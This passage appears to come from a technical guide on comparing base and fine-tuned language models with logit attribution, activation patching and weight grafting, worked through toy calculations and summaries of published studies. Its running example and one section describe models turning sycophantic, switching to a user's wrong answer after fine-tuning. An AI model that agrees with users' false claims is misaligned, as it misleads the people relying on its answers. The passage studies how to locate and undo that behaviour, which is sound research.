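| One MLP layer | +1.3 | +0.8 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Everything else | +0.7 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.9 |
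| Total | +3.0 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +2.5 |

The MLP layer's attribution rises most on false claims, but 0.8 of its 1.3 increase also appears when the claim is true. The head's attribution rises less, and only on false claims. The last column compares the two fine-tunes directly because the base model's values cancel out. The base model is still needed to tell whether the fine-tuned model gained a preference or the control lost one.

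### The worked example after fine-tuning

The small model in the previous section had a logit difference of 0 between "Yes" and "No". Suppose fine-tuning changes the two heads and the MLP but not the embedding or unembedding. On the same prompt, the stream is now (7, 1), and the scale is $\sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$ instead of 4.

| Component | Base output | Fine-tuned output | Change along (1, −1) | Base contribution | Fine-tuned contribution | Change |
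| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head 1 | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Head 2 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 2 | −0.25 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| MLP | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 2 | −0.25 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Total | (4, 4) | (7, 1) | 6 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The two heads and the MLP each moved by 2 towards "Yes", but head 1's contribution rose by only 0.3, while the others' rose by 0.45 each. Head 1's rose less because it already favoured "Yes" in the base model, and dividing by the larger scale, 5 instead of 4, shrinks that existing contribution.

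To separate the two effects, let $p = w\cdot c$ be a component's output along the token direction, so that its contribution is $p/s$. Then

$$\Delta\kappa_c = \underbrace{\Delta p\cdot\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac1{s^B}+\tfrac1{s^F}\Big)}_{\text{output}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\big(p^B+p^F\big)\Big(\tfrac1{s^F}-\tfrac1{s^B}\Big)}_{\text{scale}}.$$

For head 1, the output term is 2 × 0.225 = 0.45 and the scale term is 3 × (−0.05) = −0.15. Head 2 and the MLP each went from −1 to 1 along the token direction, so each has an average of 0 and a scale term of 0. All three components now have an output term of 0.45 because each moved by 2. The formula averages over the two orders of substitution, which individually would give head 1 output terms of 0.5 and 0.4.

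The output term is the component's activation difference projected onto the token direction and divided by a typical scale. It therefore measures the part of that difference which directly affects the choice between the two tokens.

The scale term can be large in real models because large contributions cancel. Take the earlier example of contributions of +80 and −70 with a net of 10. If the scale grows by 5% and nothing else changes, the contributions shift by −3.8 and +3.3, while the logit difference falls by only 0.5. Components that write the same vectors as before would then top the list of changes. It is safer to rank components by their output terms and report the scale term once for the whole model, which is −0.15 in the worked example.

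The scale is computed from the whole stream, though one component may have caused most of its change. If head 1 had stayed at (2, 0) while head 2 and the MLP changed, the stream would be (5, 1), the scale 3.6 and the logit difference 1.11. Undoing head 1's change would lower the logit difference by only 0.09, even with the outputs of later components held fixed. The same calculation for head 2, which has an equal output term, gives a drop of 0.46.

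### When the unembedding changed

Fine-tuning can also change the unembedding rows of the two tokens or the gains of the final norm. In many LoRA fine-tunes both are frozen, so $w^F = w^B$ and there is nothing to add. Otherwise the output term above mixes a change in what the component writes with a change in how the unembedding reads it. With a bar for the average of the two models' values, the full split is

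$$\Delta\kappa_c = \overline{1/s}\,\big(\bar w\cdot\Delta c\big) + \overline{1/s}\,\big(\Delta w\cdot\bar c\big) + \bar p\,\Delta(1/s).$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average of $w^B\cdot c^B$ and $w^F\cdot c^F$. The three terms are the changes in attribution due to the output, the unembedding and the scale, and they sum exactly to the total change.

Suppose fine-tuning also changed the unembedding row for "Yes" from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0), making the token direction (1.5, −1). The fine-tuned model's logit difference is then 1.9 instead of 1.2. One can compare the checkpoints using the base unembedding for both, the fine-tuned unembedding for both, or each model's own.

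| Change in contribution | Base unembedding | Fine-tuned unembedding | Each model's own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | 0 | −0.025 | 0.1 |
| Head 1 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| Head 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| MLP | 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.65 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Of the three altered components, head 1 has the attribution that changes least when both models use the base unembedding and most when each uses its own. By the formula, its rise of 0.7 in the second case is the sum of 0.56 from the change in output, 0.34 from the change in unembedding and −0.20 from the change in scale. The embedding writes the same vector in both models, but its attribution still rises by 0.1 because that vector has a larger dot product with the new unembedding row for "Yes".

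Only the last column adds up to the change in the models' actual logit differences, so it is the right choice for a complete account. Using the base unembedding for both models shows only whether the components now write more in a direction that already meant "Yes". The fine-tuned unembedding is more useful for a token that the base model rarely used, such as a special token from a chat template, because the base model's unembedding row for that token may be almost meaningless. If the three choices give different rankings, the unembedding term is too large to leave out.

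Some models, including GPT-2, use one matrix for both the embedding and the unembedding. In these models, a change to a token's unembedding row also changes its input embedding wherever the token occurs in the prompt.

### Attention pattern or value and output matrices

A head can contribute more to "Yes" because it attends to different tokens or because it writes something different when it attends to the same ones. The split by source token from the previous section separates these causes. For source token $j$, let

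$$r_j = w\cdot W_O W_V\,\tilde x_j$$

be the amount the head would write along the token direction if it gave all its attention to that token. The head's output along that direction is $p = \sum_j A_j r_j$, where $A_j$ is the attention weight. If the unembedding has not changed,

$$\Delta p = \sum_j \Delta A_j\,\bar r_j + \sum_j \bar A_j\,\Delta r_j ,$$

where the first sum measures the effect of the changed attention pattern and the other the effect of the changed values.

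*Who is In Charge?* (2025), a study of conflicting instructions, gives pseudocode that does this with little compute. It multiplies the token direction by the transpose of $W_O$ once for each head, then takes the dot product with the value vector at each source position. To compare two checkpoints, one runs this on both and saves the attention weights and the values $r_j$ separately instead of only their product. The pseudocode also returns the share that each group of source tokens contributes, but comparing the contributions themselves is better, because a group's share can fall merely when another group contributes more.

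In the worked example, head 1 of the base model gave 80% of its attention to the first token and 20% to "Sydney". The vectors it took from them were (0.25, −0.25) and (9, 1), so $r_j$ was 0.5 for the first token and 8 for "Sydney". The table shows two ways fine-tuning could have changed the head's output from (2, 0) to (4, 0), assuming the vector from the first token stays the same.

| | Attention to "Sydney" | Vector from "Sydney" | Effect of pattern | Effect of values |
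| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.2 | (9, 1) | | |
| Mostly the pattern changed | 0.5 | (7.75, 0.25) | +2.175 | −0.175 |
| Only the values changed | 0.2 | (19, 1) | 0 | +2 |

The output and the attribution are identical in the two cases. In one, the head now attends to the user's claim much more often. In the other, it attends to the claim as often as before but writes more than twice as much towards "Yes" when it does.

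If the first token only collects unused attention, its $r_j$ is near zero, and moving attention from it to "Sydney" works like turning the head on.

Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026), in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, compared attention patterns in Llama 2 7B and RankLLaMA, a version fine-tuned to score how relevant a document is to a search query. They excluded the first token and measured the share of the remaining attention that went to a given type of token pair. After fine-tuning, the share going from document tokens to query tokens was larger throughout layers 8 to 22. The share between identical words generally fell from layer 11 onward, although the model had become far better at ranking documents, so we can't tell from a change in attention alone whether that change helped.

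Attribution needs the raw attention weights, although leaving out the first token is sensible when describing what a head attends to. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token and 8% to the query in the base model, and 80% and 16% after fine-tuning. The query's share of the remaining attention is 80% in both models, but the fine-tuned head writes twice as much from the query. Similarly, Gema and colleagues note that in a single model, attention weights are enough to find heads that copy text literally, but not heads that transform what they attend to.

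Changes in earlier layers can alter a head's attention pattern or values even if the head's own weights ($W_Q$ and $W_K$ for the pattern, $W_V$ and $W_O$ for the values) are the same in both checkpoints.

MLP neurons allow a similar split, because a neuron's output is its activation times a vector in $W_{\text{out}}$ that is fixed within each checkpoint. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) computes how these products change after preference training. It measures the change along a toxicity probe, a direction that separates toxic from harmless text, rather than along a token direction. One can further divide each neuron's change into a part from its activation and a part from its output vector. The paper averages activations over 20 generated tokens per prompt. If each model generated its own tokens, the change also includes the effect of the different text.

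### Published comparisons

Few researchers have published component contributions for a base model and its fine-tuned version side by side. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, come closest to the procedure above. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wang and colleagues' Mary and John sentences. The mean logit difference rose from 3.56 to 6.32 after one epoch, 11.56 after three and 26.83 after a hundred.

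After three epochs, the direct contribution of head 10.10 had grown from 0.4 to 1.8. In the base model this head was a backup, copying the correct name mainly when the usual name movers were disabled, but after fine-tuning it behaved like an ordinary name mover. If both figures are in units of the logit difference, the head supplied 1.4 of the total rise of 8.0, and other components supplied most of it. Chhabra and colleagues found that most of the increase came from heads in the original circuit. After three epochs, components new to the circuit accounted for 2.2 of its total of 11.50.

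To see how a head changed, Chhabra and colleagues plotted its attention to each name against its output projected onto that name's unembedding row. Points that move along the same line indicate a changed attention pattern, and a steeper line indicates that the head writes more for the same attention. For head 9.9, one of the original name movers, attention to the repeated name fell sharply. They also copied the fine-tuned model's attention patterns into the base model, a form of cross-model patching, and found that the heads of the original circuit performed their functions better. But a plain projection omits the final normalization scale, so a head can appear stronger in the plot when the whole residual stream has grown.

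The heads that write against the correct name also became stronger, even though the training rewarded the correct name. Chhabra and colleagues connect this with earlier work on heads that suppress copying and help a model compensate for damage. The heads may also be responding to stronger output from the name movers. If earlier heads write "Mary" more strongly, a later head that opposes whatever the model is about to copy would write more strongly against "Mary", even if its own weights hadn't changed. Splitting the change in the head's output into the part due to its own weights and the part due to its changed input would test this.

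Head 10.10 is also responsible for many wrong letters in the acronym study from the previous section, so acronyms would be a good near-miss test for this fine-tune. If the head's contribution to acronyms also changed, the training did more than strengthen name copying.

In another experiment, Chhabra and colleagues replaced the correct name at the end of each training sentence with a random one. After three epochs, the logit of "Mary" on one prompt was 21.70 and that of "Elizabeth", a name not in the prompt, was 21.40. Attributing the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" cannot explain why "Elizabeth" had become almost as likely as "Mary", so this fine-tune needs a second pair of tokens. The attribution changed in the name movers, which had lost their ability to copy the correct name, but Chhabra and colleagues traced the cause to changes in the earlier heads that steer the name movers'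 attention.

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) instead compare contributions between training histories. They trained very small, two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last of five symbols, depending on the examples in the prompt. A balanced curriculum mixed both tasks equally throughout. An imbalanced one began with mostly copy-last examples and gradually moved to an equal mix. The researchers then ran DLA with a frozen scale on the final model from each successful run.

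In the balanced models, the second layer's attention contributed strongly to the correct answer on both tasks, copying the first symbol (copy-first) and copying the last (copy-last). In the imbalanced models, it contributed mostly on copy-first, and the second layer's MLP contributed mostly on copy-last. Replacing the attention layer's output with its average supported this. The imbalanced models' accuracy fell to 2% on copy-first but stayed at 99% on copy-last, while the balanced models got only about half the answers right on both tasks.

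These runs started from different random seeds, so individual heads do not correspond between models. Comparing whole layers avoids that problem. However, Bruijns and colleagues attribute only the correct token's logit rather than a logit difference.

They then fine-tuned the models to refuse one of the tasks with a special refusal token, and ran DLA again on both the original answer and the refusal token. The second layer contributed most to refusal. The paper shows the fine-tuned models' contributions side by side but does not subtract those of the pretrained models. The unembedding term could be important here, because the refusal token was reserved during pretraining but never used as an answer, and fine-tuning was likely to change its row. Bruijns and colleagues conclude from activation patching that refusal reuses the original circuit and is not just a change in the readout. Repeating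 the attribution with the pretrained unembedding would be an easy further check.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows a single attention head through the pre-training of Pythia 160M, whose training checkpoints are public. In the finished model, this head suppresses the repeated name. At each checkpoint, the paper records the head's attention to the second occurrence of the name and its direct contribution to that name's logit. Together, these measurements can show whether the head began attending to the name before it began suppressing it. But the head was chosen from the finished model, and a different head may have suppressed the name earlier in training and then stopped. Comparing all heads at each checkpoint would reveal such a change.

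Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measures such a head's effect by setting its output to zero and recording how far the correct token's logit falls. Unlike DLA, this measure includes the head's effect through later layers. If the drop grows between checkpoints while the head's direct contribution stays the same, the head has probably become more important to later components.

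An older comparison had less success with logit attribution. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained small attention-only models on text with some passages repeated many times, and control models on unique text. The models trained on repeated data were worse at copying than the controls. Hernandez and colleagues used logit attribution on two-layer models to test whether the induction head had become weaker or other heads were interfering. Both effects seemed to occur weakly, but there was no clear evidence for either.

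The loss on individual tokens was much easier to interpret. In a passage from *Harry Potter*, the control model gave the token "ley" in "unDursleyish" a probability of 68%, compared with 0.4% for the model trained on repeated data. Attribution divides such a gap among many heads, so each head's share can be small. The two models were also trained separately, so Hernandez and colleagues had to identify the induction head in each. Subtracting and averaging contributions over many repeated names might have given a clearer result, but they did not report trying this. Their experience supports using differences in the output to choose a token position first, then computing attributions there.

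*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies a related method to Olmo-3-7B-Think. For each instruction that an early checkpoint failed to follow, it fixes a pair of tokens and tracks their logit difference over eight checkpoints of supervised fine-tuning, one of preference training and three of reinforcement learning. It then attributes each logit difference to parts of the prompt instead of to layers and heads. Supervised fine-tuning changed these attributions most, and reinforcement learning changed them only modestly. Because the early checkpoint got every selected case wrong, some improvement at later checkpoints would be likely even without a systematic change. Choosing the cases from several checkpoints would reduce this bias.

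## Testing whether the located parts cause the change

A component whose contribution rose during fine-tuning may still not cause the new behaviour. A later layer may cancel its output, or other components may compensate when it is missing. Testing whether it does cause the behaviour requires changing only that component and measuring the model's output. Ablation, which switches the component off in each model in turn, takes the least compute. Cross-model patching runs one model but replaces the component's output with the same component's output from the other model on the same tokens, so it needs activations from both. Restoring or grafting moves weights between the models, and takes a lot of compute when used to search for the smallest set of weights that matters.

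### The recovered share

Let $D$ be a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference between "Yes" and "No". Write $D^B$ for the base model, $D^F$ for the fine-tuned model and $D^*$ for a model after an intervention. If one starts from the fine-tuned model and puts back part of the base model, the recovered share of the behaviour gap is

$$R = \frac{D^F - D^*}{D^F - D^B}.$$

A value of 0 means the intervention had no effect on the logit difference, and 1 means the logit difference returned fully to the base model's. A negative value means it moved further from the base model's. If the intervention instead adds part of the fine-tuned model to the base model, the numerator is $D^* - D^B$.

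The share of the gap that an intervention closes is unstable on prompts where the two models barely differ. Suppose an intervention closes 1.5 of a gap of 3 on one prompt and widens a gap of 0.1 by 0.2 on another. The shares are 50% and −200%, and their average is −75%. Dividing the total change by the total gap gives 1.3/3.1, or 42%, which summarizes the two prompts much better.

A patch can also change the logit difference without changing the answer. In the Sydney example, fine-tuning raised the difference from −2 to +1. A patch that lowers it to +0.1 recovers 30% of that gap, but "Yes" is still the more likely answer. It is therefore also worth reporting how often the answer changes.

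### Ablation in both models

A head can be ablated by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. The average is usually safer, because later layers may rely on something the head outputs for every text. A head that matters equally in both models does not explain the difference between them, so it has to be ablated in both and the effects compared.

In the worked example, setting head 2 to zero while holding the other outputs fixed lowers the fine-tuned model's logit difference from 1.2 to 0.97 and raises the base model's from 0 to 0.28. Head 2 therefore contributes 0.23 toward "Yes" in the fine-tuned model and 0.28 against it in the base model, a change of 0.51. Ablating the head only in the fine-tuned model would show less than half of this change.

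In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) compared a whole circuit this way. They studied entity tracking, using prompts that place seven objects in seven labelled boxes and require the model to name the object in one of them. They found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that are enough for the task, meaning that accuracy does not fall when every other head's output is replaced by its average. They then kept the same 72 heads active in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

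| Model | Further training | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored at most 0.01, so all three fine-tuned models clearly still use the base model's circuit. Prakash and colleagues divide the circuit's accuracy by the full model's and get 0.89 and 0.88 for the two arithmetic models. But the base model already had most of that accuracy. Arithmetic training added 16 percentage points, and only 7 of them remain in one model and 6 in the other when the 72 heads work without the other heads. Some of those remaining points may come from the MLPs, which stayed active throughout. When the researchers searched for the circuit again in each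 arithmetic model, they found 175 heads, which roughly included the original ones.

### Cross-model patching

Patching a component means saving its output when the base model runs on a prompt, then substituting that output for the component's own when the fine-tuned model runs on the same tokens. The later layers compute as usual. This tests whether the change in that component is necessary for the new behaviour. Patching the fine-tuned output into the base model tests whether the change is enough to produce the behaviour. A head's relevant output may be at an earlier token than the one used for attribution, so it makes sense to patch all positions at first and narrow them down later.

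In the worked example, head 2 writes (0, 1) in the base model and (0, −1) in the fine-tuned one. Putting the base output into the fine-tuned model while holding the MLP's output fixed changes the final stream from (7, 1) to (7, 3). The scale becomes 5.39 and the logit difference becomes 0.743. The recovered share is (1.2 − 0.743)/1.2, or 38%. Repeating the calculation in both directions for the other components gives the following shares.

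| Component | Base output into fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned output into base model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head 1 | 8% | 33% |
| Head 2 | 38% | 53% |
| MLP | 25% | 40% |
| Sum | 71% | 126% |

The shares do not add up to 100%, because each patch also changes the scale. Patching all three components at once recovers exactly 100% in either direction. In the fine-tuned model, undoing head 1's change recovers only 8%, because it also shrinks the scale, which enlarges the remaining contributions.

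These numbers assume that the MLP's output stays fixed. In a real run, the MLP reads the stream after the heads have written to it, and patching head 2 changes that stream from (5, 0) to (5, 2). The MLP might then write (1, 2), as it did in the base model, which would make the final stream (6, 4), the logit difference 0.39 and the recovery 67%. It might instead compensate by writing (3, 0), which would give (8, 2), a difference of 1.03 and a recovery of only 14%. Patching with the MLP frozen measures the head's direct effect, and patching with it live measures the head's total effect, so it is worth running both.

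Prakash and colleagues introduced this method and called it cross-model activation patching. They copied activations from the circuit's components in the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B, which then did better at entity tracking. This improvement is more convincing than a drop in performance would be, since almost any unfamiliar vector can make a model worse. The heads in this circuit pass along the position of the queried box, and the last group of heads uses that position to attend to the right object. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models mainly improved at handling this positional information.

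Their study covers one task and one family of 7B models. Chhabra and colleagues later patched attention patterns in GPT-2 small and also found evidence of stronger versions of existing heads.

### Restoring and grafting weights

Restoring a layer or head means copying its weights from the base model into the fine-tuned model, and grafting means copying its fine-tuned weights into the base model. A head's weights are its $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. With grouped-query attention, the heads in a group share $W_K$ and $W_V$, so restoring those matrices affects every head in the group. If the developers fine-tuned with LoRA, removing the adapter from a matrix restores it.

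The altered model can answer any prompt at any length without saved activations, so one can count sycophantic answers in whole conversations instead of measuring a logit difference at a single position.

Restoring a component's base weights tests only the component's own change, whereas patching in its base output also undoes the changes in its input from earlier layers. In an earlier example, changes in a component's weight and input together raised its output from 2 to 6. Patching the base output into the fine-tuned model changes the output back to 2. Restoring the base weight gives 4, because the input still comes from the fine-tuned model. Putting the fine-tuned weight into the base model gives 3.

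If patching a layer-20 head recovers half the gap but restoring its weights recovers nothing, the head is passing on a change that began elsewhere. Restoring earlier layers one at a time is a simple way to look for the origin and takes at most 32 evaluations in a 32-layer model.

One can also graft individual weights. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, did this with RoBERTa-base, an older model that fills in missing words, on 13 classification tasks. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights, the grafted model is

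$$\theta(\gamma) = \theta^B + \gamma\odot(\theta^F - \theta^B),$$

where $\gamma$ is 1 for each weight that comes from the fine-tuned model and 0 for the rest. The search starts with the weights that moved most and then adjusts the selection to reduce the loss on the task.

Grafting fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the model, kept over 95% of the fine-tuned performance on each task with the larger training sets. On movie reviews, accuracy was 92.4% after grafting and 92.3% with all the fine-tuned weights. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, it was 84.7% after grafting and 88.0% with all the fine-tuned weights. The graft therefore kept 96% of the fine-tuned accuracy on QNLI, but it recovered a smaller share of the improvement from fine-tuning. If the base model guessed and scored 50%, the graft recovered 34.7 of 38 points, or 91%.

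Selecting the weights that moved most worked much worse when the selection was small, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance even for single weights. Panigrahi and colleagues also tried setting the unselected weights to zero instead of their base values. Without retraining, the model lost the skill even when it kept 90% of its weights, which is a good reason to restore weights rather than delete them.

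The search looks for a set of weights that is enough for the task, and other sets might work equally well. The result also depends on the optimizer. These models were trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. After training with AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, small grafts performed poorly unless the training penalised the total movement of the weights. Even the sparse reinforcement learning updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured changed at least 4% of the weights, so 0.01% may be too low an estimate for a current chat model.

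### Importance for the task and responsibility for the change

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) asked whether the layers that change most also matter most. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets, two each for sentiment, question answering and translation. They measured how much each layer's attention patterns changed, and used the logit lens to measure how well the residual stream at each layer predicts the right answer.

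To measure importance, they used edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection from one component's output to another's input, and patching every edge separately would take far too many runs. Attribution patching estimates the effects from a gradient instead. For an edge into component $v$, the score is

$$S = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{a_v} D \cdot \big(a_v(x) - a_v(x')\big)\big]\Big|,$$

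where $a_v$ is the input of $v$, $x$ is a normal prompt and $x'$ is a corrupted version of it. In a film review, for example, Li and colleagues replaced the word "tedious" with a mask. The gradient estimates how much $D$ changes for a small change in the input, and the bracket is the part of the input that depends on the missing word.

The 400 highest-scoring edges belonged to components in relatively few layers, while the changes in attention were spread more evenly. The layers whose attention changed most were often not those with the highest scores. Li and colleagues checked the scores with real patching, replacing what the top 400 edges carry with values from the corrupted run. This cut performance by 79 to 86%, compared with 44 to 67% for 400 random edges. The high-scoring edges therefore matter more than random ones, although patching random edges also has a large effect.

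Both runs behind a score use the fine-tuned model, so the score measures a part's importance for the task in that model, not its responsibility for the difference between the two models. A head that recognises "tedious" equally well before and after fine-tuning gets a high score but explains none of the improvement. Fine-tuning may also teach an MLP to promote the words "positive" and "negative" on every review, so that the model answers in the right format. This could improve accuracy a great deal, but the MLP's score would be close to zero because it would write the same thing with or without "tedious". The mismatch that Li and colleagues found is a good reason not to treat a large change as an important one, but it doesn't show that the large changes were irrelevant to the improvement.

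One can adapt the estimate to compare models by replacing the corrupted run with a run of the base model on the same prompt:

$$D^* - D^F \approx \nabla_c D^F\cdot(c^B - c^F).$$

In the worked example, the gradient at the fine-tuned stream (7, 1) is (0.032, −0.224). The base output of head 2 differs from the fine-tuned output by (0, 2), so the estimated change is −0.448, a recovery of 37%. The estimates for head 1 and the MLP are 5% and 21%. The exact values are 38% for head 2, 8% for head 1 and 25% for the MLP. Differences between real models can be too large for a linear estimate, so the estimate is most useful for choosing which components to patch properly.

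Another experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to testing the change itself. Fine-tuning on one task usually made the model worse at unrelated tasks, especially when the tasks shared many important components. When the researchers froze the shared components and fine-tuned only the rest, the model lost less performance on the other tasks, so changes in the shared components had caused part of the damage. This test requires a new training run, so it can't be done by someone who has only the released weights.

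Li and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Xu Wang and colleagues that followed circuits through fine-tuning on mathematical tasks. Fine-tuning mostly rearranged the connections between components and seldom added or removed components. A list of important heads could therefore stay almost the same while the connections between them changed.

### Sycophancy heads before and after instruction tuning

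In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a behaviour close to the running example. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice science questions that it could answer correctly, then added a user's claim that a wrong option was right. They kept the questions on which the model switched to the user's answer. Then they patched activations from the prompt without the opinion into the prompt with it, and measured how far the logit difference returned to its original value. Their measure has the same form as the recovered share above, but it compares two prompts in one model.

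The residual stream at the last token begins to carry the opinion around layer 12, but the logit lens gives each of the four answers a probability near 25% until layer 16. A small group of early heads adds the opinion to this stream, and later heads retrieve an answer that agrees with it. Replacing the outputs of the four strongest early heads with their outputs on the prompt without the opinion cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

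DLA uses the same unembedding as the logit lens, so on its own it would miss these early heads and credit the later ones. In a further test, Chen and colleagues moved an early head's output to an unrelated question, where it promoted the original question's wrong answer only about a fifth as strongly as a late head's output did. This suggests that DLA would miss the early heads because they probably carry a pointer to the option that the user named, which means little in another prompt.

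A control prompt with no opinion helped separate the two groups. It swapped the labels of two options, for example moving the correct answer from D to B. The late heads also mattered for this change, while the early heads mattered mainly when the prompt contained an opinion.

The base model already had both groups. Chen and colleagues ranked the heads in Llama-3.1-8B and in its instruct version by patching effect and compared the top ten from each.

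| | Early heads | Late heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared among the top ten | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects between models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of instruct effects on base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect in the base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect in the instruct model | 0.116 | 0.118 |

The averages cover the ten strongest heads of the instruct model. Post-training seems to have strengthened the heads that carry the opinion without changing answer retrieval. The rise from 0.051 to 0.116 probably overstates the strengthening slightly, because choosing heads for their strength in the instruct model favours those that grew. The slope of 1.33, which covers all the early heads, suggests a smaller increase. The instruct model also received prompts in its chat template while the base model received plain text, so the format may explain part of the difference.

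Since each patching experiment stayed within one model, the results do not show where the increase came from. The early heads' own weights may have changed, or the heads may receive a stronger signal from earlier layers. Restoring the heads' base weights in the instruct model would distinguish these explanations. Patching their outputs from the base model into the instruct model would measure how much of the extra sycophancy they account for.

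The same early heads mattered when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", just four of the top ten heads were the same. Some of the other heads that became important seem to suppress the model's original answer. A test that used only stated opinions would therefore miss part of what makes a model give in to a user.

### Lexical task heads

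Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) also compared base and instruct models in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They looked for heads whose output, read through the logit lens, names the task instead of the answer. For example, when a prompt asks for the capital of Japan, one such head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives "cities", while other heads retrieve "Tokyo". They counted a head as a lexical task head if a word for the task was among its top ten tokens on at least 10% of the prompts.

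In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the base model already had such heads, and they largely overlapped with those of the instruct version. The instruct versions had more of them for most tasks, but the count depends on a threshold, so a new head can be counted when "cities" moves from eleventh place to tenth.

Yang and colleagues tested what the heads do by averaging their outputs on successful prompts, scaling up the averages and inserting them into prompts on which the model had failed. This corrected some answers, and the effect was similar in base and instruct models. As with Chen and colleagues' late heads, post-training seems to have kept a mechanism that already worked. Each test also stayed within one model, so the tests don't measure how much the additional heads contribute to the instruct model's better performance.

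Direct logit attribution on the "Tokyo" logit minus the "Kyoto" logit would assign a small score to a head that writes "cities". The logit lens can show what this head writes, which it can't do for Chen and colleagues' early heads, but only if one looks for words other than the answer.

### Self-repair, interactions and mismatched activations

An important head can look unimportant when patched because other components compensate for the change, which researchers call self-repair. In GPT-2 small, for example, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that stand in for the name movers. Heads that suppress the correct name can also compensate, since they may suppress it less when other heads promote it less.

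Running DLA again after the patch can reveal self-repair. If the patch lowers a head's own contribution by 1.0 but the logit difference by only 0.3, something else added 0.7, and the new contributions show which components grew. If they all grew in proportion, the cause is a smaller normalization scale. If one later head grew much more than the rest, one can hold its output fixed or patch it together with the original head. This check is useful in both models because fine-tuning may have strengthened the later head's ability to compensate.

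Patching in only one direction can also mislead when changes interact. Suppose fine-tuning taught one head to detect a user's claim and another to act on it, and the behaviour needs both changes. Restoring either head to its base version would then recover 100% of the gap, while grafting either one alone into the base model would recover nothing, so the same head would look essential or useless depending on the direction. If each change is enough by itself, restoring one head would recover nothing and grafting one would recover 100%.

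Yang and colleagues observed an interaction of this kind within a model. When they strengthened the lexical task heads, more of the retrieval heads produced the right answer, and each one promoted it more strongly. Patching components together and comparing the result with the sum of the separate patches tests for such an interaction. In the worked example, heads 1 and 2 recover 8% and 38% separately but 60% together, even with the MLP frozen. Testing every pair among 1,024 heads would take over half a million patches, so adding heads one at a time in order of their separate effects, as Chen and colleagues did, is more practical.

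A patched activation may also be unsuitable for the model that receives it. The fine-tuned model's later layers could incorrectly process features whose directions changed in training, such as the few thousand that Lindsey and colleagues found. Sycophancy might then disappear only because the patch damaged the model, and the result would look like a successful recovery.

A few checks can show whether a patching result is misleading. Patching a model with its own saved output should change nothing, so any change indicates a bug. Another check is to add a random vector to the fine-tuned output, with the same length as the difference between the two models' outputs. If this recovers as much of the gap as the real patch, the recovery is weak evidence of what the component learned. The patched model should also still confirm true claims and predict ordinary text about as well as it did before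 patching.

Patching from a control fine-tune also helps, since its activations should fit the sycophantic model better than the base model's do. If the control's head output reduces sycophancy as much as the base model's does, the head's relevant change is specific to the sycophantic training. If only the base model's output reduces it, both fine-tunes share the relevant change, such as learning to answer in a chat format.
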